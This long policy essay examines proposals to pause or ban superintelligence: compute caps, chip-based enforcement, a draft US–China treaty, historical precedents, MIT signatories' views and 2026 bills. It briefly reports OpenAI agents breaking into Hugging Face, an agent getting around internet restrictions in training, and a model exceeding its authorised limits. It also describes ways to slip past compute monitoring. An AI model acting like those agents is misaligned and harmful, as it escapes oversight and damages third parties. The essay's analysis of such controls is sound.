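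The third part is liability, which he thinks legislators could clarify quickly. If a system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, everyone responsible for it would be liable for the harm it did, without proof of fault. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the capped compute. Judges could order a dangerous training run to stop. Like Dean Ball, Aguirre accepts that liability is not enough to prevent the largest disasters.

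So he adds a five-tier licensing system. In the upper tiers, developers would need a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe.

| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
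| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limited risk of major harm, and a permanent off switch |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably belong in RT-3, so OpenAI would have needed approval before training them. The lower four tiers are hard to apply before training because they depend on abilities that a developer may discover only afterward. FLI had the same problem with "more powerful than GPT-4". Only RT-4 depends on a number the developer can calculate beforehand.

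Much of the enforcement would happen inside the chips. A regulator or manufacturer could license a fixed amount of computation at a time, and a chip would stop when its licence ran out. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list. A chip's location would be hard to fake, because a signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip returns a signed message within two milliseconds of a request, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

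Aguirre wants the United States to act first by asking companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. It would lift that pause if other countries refused to follow. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency could lower the compute caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if researchers found provable safety guarantees.

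### The draft treaty

The full treaty text appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues summarise the treaty in a report of the same title in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They present it as what the 2025 statement's prohibition "could look like in practice".

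| | Aguirre's plan | The draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Oversight begins at | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²² FLOP, or any cluster larger than 16 H100s |
| Cap on running speed | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No fixed cap, but the treaty's technical body could impose limits |
| Other activities covered | Release of capable systems | Chip production and sales, and research on better algorithms, AI chips and distributed training |
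| Who checks | National regulators and later an international agency, mainly through reports from the chips | American and Chinese inspectors on site, a joint technical body and intelligence agencies |
| Penalties | Strict liability, criminal charges, court orders, loss of access to chips | Sanctions, surrender of chips, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes |

The treaty's training cap is a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. Nobody could train another GPT-4 without special permission, although people could keep using existing models. This goes much further than the 2025 statement, which would probably not have stopped anyone immediately. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous and they want to prevent AI that can automate AI research. They think the halt might have to last for decades. *How to Catch a GPU*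 (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists caps from other proposals, including 10²⁵ FLOP in "Building the Pause Button" and 10²⁷ in "A Narrow Path".

Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to give inspectors its code and supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The 16-chip limit supports the compute limits because, even under good conditions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

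The treaty has a serious weakness in its rules for suspected secret sites. Inspecting one requires the consent of every member of the executive council, initially the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The authors expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the final penalty, a military strike, is a believable threat against a small country and much less so against either of these two.

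Leaving would also be difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice so that members could respond if an outsider was catching up. Four months is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. He would also have the agreement expire after five years unless members had agreed on conditions for relaxing it or voted for an extension. The expiry date would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race.

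The paper concedes that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argues that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. It also accepts that the political will for its proposed treaty does not yet exist.

### Why are large training runs hard to hide?

Few companies can make the necessary chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' plants could track each new chip to its data centre.

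Finding the chips that already exist is harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Power use and cooling also reveal large data centres. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A thousand chips need only the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container.

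The next table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each cap, using the treaty's assumption that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

| H100s at the site | Visible to satellites? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 4 months | 300 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 1 day | 3 years |
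| 100,000 | Yes, and hard to disguise | 3 hours | 4 months |

A low cap leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to police. Breaking Aguirre's cap in a reasonable time requires a site that satellites can probably see, but the hardware needed to break the treaty's cap fits in a shipping container, so the treaty also relies on chip registers, sales records and whistleblowers. Even Aguirre's cap isn't secure against a determined government. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the largest of these would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in four months.

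At a declared site, inspectors would check the chips against a register, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. With 2025 methods, chips need to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent large-scale training but still allow models to run. Inspectors could also repeat some of the operator's declared computations and compare the results. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

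Aguirre thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version of remote control. The treaty starts with on-site inspectors instead, on the grounds that owners could defeat those features and that secure versions will probably take another two to five years. This caution seems right when the owner is a government, which can take a chip apart in its own laboratory.

### How does a compute cap age?

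A fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, then after *t* years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If *a* is 3, training an equally good model three years later would take 2 × 10²⁵ / 27, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the treaty's cap.

Scher and colleagues take the factor of 3 from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the slow end, a new GPT-4 would take 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years and would not fit under the treaty's cap until year five. At the fast end, it would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP after three years and would fit under the cap in less than two. Aguirre cites a yearly factor of 2.5 for image recognition.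 Some progress also comes in sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

Suppose that training a superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, a figure made up for illustration. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, the training run would fit under Aguirre's cap in about two years and under the treaty's lower cap in a little over eight, about six years later.

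Both plans allow officials to lower the caps, but each reduction means looking for smaller sites. At the same rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 after about four years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they do not want governments to monitor them.

Growth in the supply of chips also weakens an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the level where development paused. In one example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Matched safety research that both sides can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a halt lasting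 decades would need limits on chip production, which the draft treaty would allow.

#### Ways around the cap

Developers can improve a finished model by training it further. Aguirre would count the computation used for this toward the model's total, and the treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. But a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that doesn't have to be declared, could reach that limit in about ten weeks.

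In distributed training, chips at many sites work on one model over ordinary connections, so the size of each site would be almost irrelevant. Ten thousand chips could be split into 625 groups of 16. The treaty would ban both distributed training and research into it, but an inspector who found one group might see nothing unusual.

Neither plan can fully solve the problem of openly released models, because nobody can recall files that people have already copied. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them openly released. The treaty would not try to stop people from using the released models, only from making large modifications to them.

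#### Restricting research

The treaty would ban research into more efficient general-purpose AI so that its compute cap would become outdated more slowly. Finke agrees that a compute cap alone would not stop progress. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The proposal estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so following many of them might be feasible.

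*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need compute to test ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. Both facts make a ban easier to verify, and the first means that a compute cap would itself slow research. But the paper also predicts that AI will automate research, after which interviews with people would reveal much less.

A research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to defend, because ideas are easier to hide than data centres and a ban would restrict what scientists may publish. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates free speech. Without a research ban, though, officials would have to keep lowering the cap.

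### The "FDA for AI"

Tegmark has a simpler proposal. In September, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that he wants an "FDA for AI", which would have to approve AI systems before their release. He has proposed this since 2023.

A law that required companies to prove their AI systems safe before getting approval could prohibit superintelligence without using the word. Nobody can currently show that people would keep control of a superintelligence, so every application to build one would fail. But the law would allow superintelligence as soon as one company met the standard, whereas FLI's statement also requires public support. Such a law may also be easier to pass than a ban, since Americans seem to prefer mandatory safety standards.

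Whether an FDA-style regulator would work depends on when a company needs approval. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people and again to sell it. Tegmark usually talks about permission to sell. A drug company earns nothing from a medicine it cannot sell, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to write software and help build the next one. A regulator that controlled only sales would therefore not stop companies from developing superintelligence. Aguirre's two highest tiers close this gap because they apply before training.

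Officials under pressure from a large company might also lower the standard of proof, whereas a compute cap at least sets a number that outsiders can check. An American regulator could keep a Chinese system off the American market but could not stop a Chinese company from building it, so Tegmark would still need a treaty.

### Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cloning

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has kept the number of nuclear states small. Making the material for a bomb takes large, specialised plants, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The treaty has failed where governments wanted a bomb badly enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

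Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce and hard to make. But the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold every year, while the amount of uranium a bomb needs does not, and companies already own millions of the chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, which made it easier for them to accept. The world has survived several failures of nuclear non-proliferation, whereas one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, according to the proposed AI treaty.

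The Biological Weapons Convention is closer to a prohibition. It binds 189 parties, and Finke notes that none has withdrawn. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. The United States and Russia still accuse each other of violations. A weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory, so even good inspectors might miss it. AI training is easier to detect for now, as nuclear weapons work is, but each improvement in algorithms makes it easier to hide.

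The best precedent for a numerical cap is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns. It slowed shipbuilding for more than a decade, although Finke notes that several countries violated its terms or spirit before Japan gave notice that it would leave.

Human cloning is the campaigners' most encouraging example. Many countries ban it, and nobody has credibly demonstrated producing a cloned baby, even though the United Nations has only a non-binding declaration against it and the United States has no federal ban. The rule has held mainly because few people want to break it. Cloning often fails in animals, it offers little profit or military advantage, and a scientist who tried it on people would probably lose their career. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies, other scientists condemned him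 and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

AI companies, by contrast, expect enormous profits from more capable systems, and governments expect military power. Aguirre acknowledges the difference in a note, writing that armies chose not to create cloned soldiers and that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

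## How have Tegmark's MIT colleagues responded?

At least eight MIT professors, including Tegmark, appear to have signed the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement or both. Two of them have explained their views on AI in some detail, and both put other concerns ahead of loss of control. The economist Daron Acemoglu worries most about work and who benefits from AI, and the computer scientist Phillip Isola worries most about weapons.

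### How many people at MIT signed?

Career Settler's blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) preserves an early copy of the 2023 list. That copy has 1,341 entries, 14 of which plausibly belong to people who worked or studied at MIT.

| Group | Names |
|---|---|
| Professors (6) | Max Tegmark and Pablo Jarillo-Herrero (physics), Phillip Isola (computer science), George Verghese (electrical and biomedical engineering), Pattie Maes (Media Lab), Donca Steriade (linguistics) |
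| Researchers and students (8) | Valdemar Danry, Nataliya Kosmyna, Joseph Kwon, Ziming Liu, Pat Pataranutaporn, Camilo Rojas, Tony Wang, Nathan Whitmore |

Three other entries give MIT as an affiliation but look doubtful, including one for a PhD student in "Pugilism". Pranksters were adding false names at the time, and the copy lists several people twice, so even the plausible entries are uncertain. We know that Isola, Kwon and Rojas signed because they discussed the letter with Struckman and Kupiec, the MIT students who interviewed signatories that spring.

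The true number is higher than 14. The copy covers only about 4% of the signatures FLI eventually collected, and it omits at least two MIT signatories, Acemoglu and the PhD student Samuel Tenka. Struckman and Kupiec emailed about 40 people who were probably extra signatories they sought out at MIT. That gives a rough idea of how many others there were, though some of the 40 may have been former students or staff of affiliated institutes.

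Few of the 14 did research close to Tegmark's. Liu had worked with him on the theory of grokking, but at least five of the others were at the Media Lab, where Maes and Rojas worked together on wearable devices. Colleagues there may have passed the letter to one another. The copy also lists a Joshua Engels, then an engineer at the company ThirdAI. He is probably the Engels who joined Tegmark's group after signing and led its Compton constant paper.

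Hardin names two MIT professors, Acemoglu and the physicist Frank Wilczek, among the first signatories of the 2025 statement. Others at MIT may be among the tens of thousands who signed later.

### Do the signatures commit MIT?

MIT wrote neither the pause letter nor the 2025 superintelligence statement. FLI collected the signatures from individuals, and their listed affiliations don't mean that their employers agree. Nor does FLI's press release on the 2025 statement show MIT's support by calling Tegmark "a professor doing AI research at MIT".

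In late 2023 a committee of MIT leaders and scholars published policy briefs recommending that the US government extend existing regulation and liability law to AI. This approach is closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan wanted than to a pause. But the briefs were about AI policy in general, so they are not a judgment on either of FLI's documents.

### Why did Acemoglu sign?

Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, signed both documents. In July 2026, after signing a separate statement by economists, he wrote that the industry's focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). He wanted developers to build AI that complements people instead.

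Whether an AI system complements or displaces people can depend on how an employer uses it. A hospital could give nurses a diagnostic program to let them do some work that now needs a doctor, or it could use the same program to employ fewer nurses. *Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson, argues that new technology does not enrich most people automatically, but does when workers and citizens have enough power to influence how companies use it. On this view, a few companies that control AI are a danger even if they never lose control of it. Both Future of Life Institute documents leave room for such concerns, since they mention people's economic future as well as loss of control.

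Acemoglu also doubts that AI will transform the economy quickly. In 2024 he estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. AI has improved a great deal since, so the estimate may prove too low. But his position shows that someone can sign a call to prohibit superintelligence without expecting an intelligence explosion.

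His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence either. Tenka, who was studying at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, made a similar point in 2023. He told Struckman and Kupiec that the AI of the time was nowhere near human cognition, but that "in many jobs it just needs to be good enough". He wrote and did mathematics himself, and felt "vaguely threatened".

This makes the 2025 statement a rather poor fit for Acemoglu's purpose. He objects to the pursuit of AGI, which the statement would allow. A company could obey the prohibition and still replace most of its staff. The statement might help him indirectly, by making it harder for companies to present replacing people as an acceptable goal, but he would need other policies to change what they build.

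Acemoglu calls this "steering" AI, and some people think governments would do it badly. One critic quoted by Axios said that the people who "steered" nuclear power had destroyed it, and that premature state direction was killing technology in Europe. Tegmark uses nuclear safety rules as a model for AI. The critic is right that a government can pick the wrong direction and that such mistakes can last for decades. But when governments do nothing, companies choose which AI systems to build, and Acemoglu complains that they are choosing badly.

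### What are Wilczek's reasons?

Wilczek's published views are much closer to Tegmark's. Hardin lists him as a signatory of the 2025 statement but doesn't quote him. In spring 2014, a few weeks before FLI's launch event, Wilczek published a newspaper article with Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

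They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. Acemoglu is mainly concerned with the short-term problem, while the campaign to prohibit superintelligence is mainly about the long-term one.

The article is limited evidence of why Wilczek signed in 2025. It was 11 years old by then, and he was one of four authors, so he may not have chosen its emphasis. It also called for more research on the risks, not a halt. His signature suggests that he, like FLI, came to think research was not enough, but the article cannot show why.

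### What did Isola want?

Of the six professors on the early list, Struckman and Kupiec name only Isola as an interviewee. He studies computer vision and machine learning, and had spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher. He told Struckman on 8 May 2023 that the rush was "all happening because of competition", by which he meant incentives to gain power as well as money. He did not blame the developers' motives. His explanation is close to Tegmark's account of Moloch.

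He thought that the unrestrained speed of development was "probably not the right model for the present time". He understood why developers moved fast, since that can be the quickest way to solve problems and the consequences are very hard to anticipate. He said many people take the pragmatic view that regulation has to wait for a first catastrophe. He was fairly hopeful about the Biden administration. He thought it would "probably mess it up", but he preferred that to a government that ignored the issue.

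Isola worried most about the use of AI in war. He expected many countries to adapt the models for military purposes and thought that "whatever country has the most powerful AI has an advantage", which would create an arms race. Tegmark says that the race to superintelligence has no winner. They can both be right, because Isola was talking about countries adapting models that people can still control. A country could win that arms race and still lose in a race to superintelligence. But the pause proposed in 2023 would have done little about Isola's worry, since armies could have kept adapting GPT-4 and weaker models.

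Isola told Struckman he would be more comfortable if AI development were "just happening in a research context". This is almost the opposite of the call for a pause he had signed, in which FLI wanted companies to stop training stronger models but was content for them to keep selling existing ones. Isola would have preferred the research to continue without the commercial competition.

His idea directly addresses the cause he identified, but he admitted that research and commerce are difficult to separate. Companies pay for the largest training runs because they expect to sell the results, and few universities could afford to fund such runs. A research-only rule would greatly slow frontier AI, perhaps more than a six-month pause would. But it would not guarantee safety. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still under evaluation, so a ban on commercial use alone would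 not have prevented the attack.

He was also uncertain whether developers should release systems like these as open models. He had supported open-source software all his life, but found the question "deeply uncomfortable" to think about. He raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would rule out most such releases.

Isola was excited about AI's uses in biology and drug discovery, and his views did not come from hostility to the technology. He said he had gone into the field to understand intelligence, including human intelligence. His interview counts as qualified support for the 2023 letter, but he gave it more than two years before the 2025 statement, so it is weak evidence of what he would think of a prohibition.

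### What did students and other researchers say?

Joseph Kwon worked on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations. He told Struckman and Kupiec that he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, "even if the moratorium failed". Tegmark later said that the letter had succeeded without a pause.

Camilo Rojas was more concerned with how companies design chatbots. He thought it unnecessary and even dangerous for them to seem human. People form strong bonds with coaches, he said, so a version of ChatGPT presented as a "coach" could unintentionally hurt users' feelings or affect their relationships. He also complained that researchers often had no idea what the models were doing. A pause might have given them time to find out, but the coach would have remained available. Rojas still saw "huge potential" for AI to reduce inequality and make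 education easier to get.

Struckman and Kupiec praised FLI for making a concrete proposal, and ended their paper by asking computer scientists to slow down and consider the context of their work. They added that they held their opinions loosely. They had just spent weeks talking mostly to signatories, which may have influenced them.

They also interviewed Yu-Ting Kuo, an adjunct professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management who did not sign. Kuo founded Microsoft's computer vision group and retired as a corporate vice president in 2021. He particularly regretted the group's 2015 release of an open facial recognition system. His team had been excited to make it available to everyone and had not imagined that government agencies would use it to harm citizens. "We used to argue that tech is neutral," he said, and he now called that argument his excuse.

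Kuo thought developers build their own values into their products, often without noticing. He also criticised the low pay of the workers who label training data. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues, who rejected the letter, made the same complaints, but the paper does not give Kuo's reason for not signing. It would be wrong to count him as an opponent. He had seen first-hand how a company with good intentions can release something harmful, which is an argument for more caution whether or not one wants a pause.

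### What divides them?

These people disagree mainly about which harm comes first, and this affects what they would want from a law. If scientists showed that people could keep control of a superintelligence, the danger Wilczek described in 2014 would mostly disappear, and the first condition for lifting the prohibition would be nearly met. Acemoglu's objection would remain and might become more urgent, because employers would find a controllable machine more useful. He could then rely only on the second condition, public buy-in.

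Even if superintelligence is decades away, as many sceptics expect, Acemoglu and Tenka would still worry about jobs, Isola about weapons and Rojas about chatbots that pass for people, because all of these problems can arise with much weaker systems. Someone who expects superintelligence within years, as Tegmark does, has a good reason to put the prohibition first, but a person who doubts that timeline would probably put the same political effort into labour policy, arms control or consumer protection.

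A government could pursue all of these aims, so people who disagree about which should come first can still sign the same document, especially a short one. In its FAQ on the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent" and said that this was fine.

### Do they speak for the faculty?

MIT has a little over 1,000 professors, so the eight known signatories are less than 1% of them. Even if the true number were five times as high, signatories would still be a small minority.

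Professors who did not sign are not necessarily opposed. They may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, disliked open letters in general, or agreed with too little of it to sign. Finding out what the faculty thinks would require surveying a random sample of professors about each document separately.

The signatories are not typical of MIT's AI researchers either. Acemoglu is an economist, Steriade a linguist, and Wilczek and Jarillo-Herrero are physicists known for work in other areas. Their signatures show that concern about AI extends well beyond computer science, but provide little evidence of what the people who build AI systems at MIT believe. Isola's interview is better evidence of that, though he is only one person.

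## What have the campaigns changed?

No laboratory paused in 2023. OpenAI and its rivals went on to train models more powerful than GPT-4 in larger training runs. In *The Pause Letter* (March 2024), published on the letter's first anniversary, FLI admitted that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. But it also pointed to a year of government activity, including President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global AI Safety Summit, held in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act.

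The letter probably had little influence on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, almost two years earlier. The letter's effect on the other events is harder to judge.

### Did the letter cause what followed it?

Six months after the pause letter came out, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that it had had more impact than he expected. He pointed to US Senate hearings with technology executives and the upcoming British summit.

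The letter got people talking about a pause. Critics wrote replies, journalists around the world covered the letter, and Altman had to answer questions about it. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and GPT-4 in the same month as the letter, so politicians had good reasons to question AI companies even without the letter.

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, two months after the letter. Tegmark believes the letter had made it acceptable to express such fears. That is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Altman and Hinton signed the statement but had not signed the letter. The statement committed Altman's company to nothing, which may explain his choice better than a change of mind would.

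The case is similar for the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. FLI wanted governments there to agree on how severe the risks were, accept the need for a unified global response and embrace urgent intervention. The attending countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a potential for catastrophic harm and promised cooperation, but they did not agree to a pause. Showing that the letter influenced the summit would require evidence from the officials who planned it, such as a memo or an interview. Tegmark's account is weaker evidence because he had an interest in the letter's success.

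In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the danger did not rise until the end of 2024, so the letter had no obvious immediate effect on it.

Some companies adopted the idea of a conditional pause. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists promises by Anthropic in 2023 and by OpenAI and Meta in 2025 to stop or delay development if they could not make it safe. Each company would decide for itself when to do so. Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

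### The proposals of 2026

Slowing or stopping frontier AI became a subject for legislation in 2026, but none of the main proposals had become binding law by the start of December.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | What it involves | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration | A renewed call for a prohibition on superintelligence | None |
| July | "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from scientists and AI company employees | Ways to slow frontier AI deliberately | None |
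| 8 September | Alex Sobel's bill in the House of Commons | A British ban and work towards an international one | Not law, and the government opposes it |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Outside evaluators inside companies, and coordination on pace | None |
| 23–24 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bills in Congress | A permanent American ban and a temporary pause | Not law, in committee in both chambers |
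| 29 September | The White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary and unenforceable |

FLI also took its campaign to Washington, organising the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation at which Sanders spoke on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tegmark briefed senators from both parties that month and said that concern was finally breaking through, Cirrone reported. But the Senate soon blocked even a much narrower measure than a prohibition, Republican senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so this doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill.

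### Companies agree to talk about pace

More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", including senior employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the most advanced development, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by Democracy Now!). This is a smaller commitment than slowing development. Tegmark took the request to mean that the industry should at least build some brakes.

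Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his September essay: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. In 2023 Altman had said the pause letter lacked technical detail, so his public support for pacing is a real change. But an evaluator may be able to report a problem without having the power to stop a training run.

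By then two companies had also paused some of their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

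OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported a few days later that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

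These pauses went further than anything companies did in response to the 2023 letter, but FLI had wanted a verifiable halt of at least six months by every key developer. In 2026 each company chose what to stop and when to restart, while its rivals could continue. The companies also stopped because of particular failures, and a developer that expects to fix a fault in a few weeks can pause without accepting Tegmark's argument about superintelligence.

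### The British bill

Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech arguing for a new law. UK Parliament (2026) lists the motion on the agenda for 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what a system could do, covering AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the authorities. Tegmark suggested a similar approach in his debate with Dean Ball. The bill also includes powers over "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence, because a developer may not discover such an ability until it has built the system. The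 bill's stated purposes include monitoring and restriction as well as preventing development.

These powers could make the bill workable, but also much broader than its title suggests. Chips and ordinary AI models might both count as precursors. As with the compute caps in the proposed treaties, much would depend on where officials set the limit.

In a letter dated 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government left open the possibility of narrower measures against national security risks.

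MPs were due to debate the bill at its second reading on 13 November. If it passed, it would still have to get through a committee, further Commons votes and the House of Lords. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and often serve to pressure ministers. Sobel accepted in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but said it would force the government to face the danger.

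Burnham has since moved some way towards the campaigners' concerns. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and that controlling AI would be Britain's main goal when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. His stated aim is human control at every level of AI development. The compact could include a prohibition, but he did not promise one, and countries that want to develop AI faster would have to agree to the compact.

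### The American bills

Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went further than FLI had in either document. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence permanently, whereas FLI's statement would allow the ban to be lifted once scientists and the public agree. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had made safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval.

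The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version's pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the department could adjust each year. That threshold is less than half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The 2023 letter would have let companies keep improving such systems.

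The sponsors use more than one definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AGI, which the 2025 statement does not. But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that requires AI to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems that could disempower humanity. A court would go by the final text of the law, but the difference supports Ball's complaint that superintelligence is hard to define.

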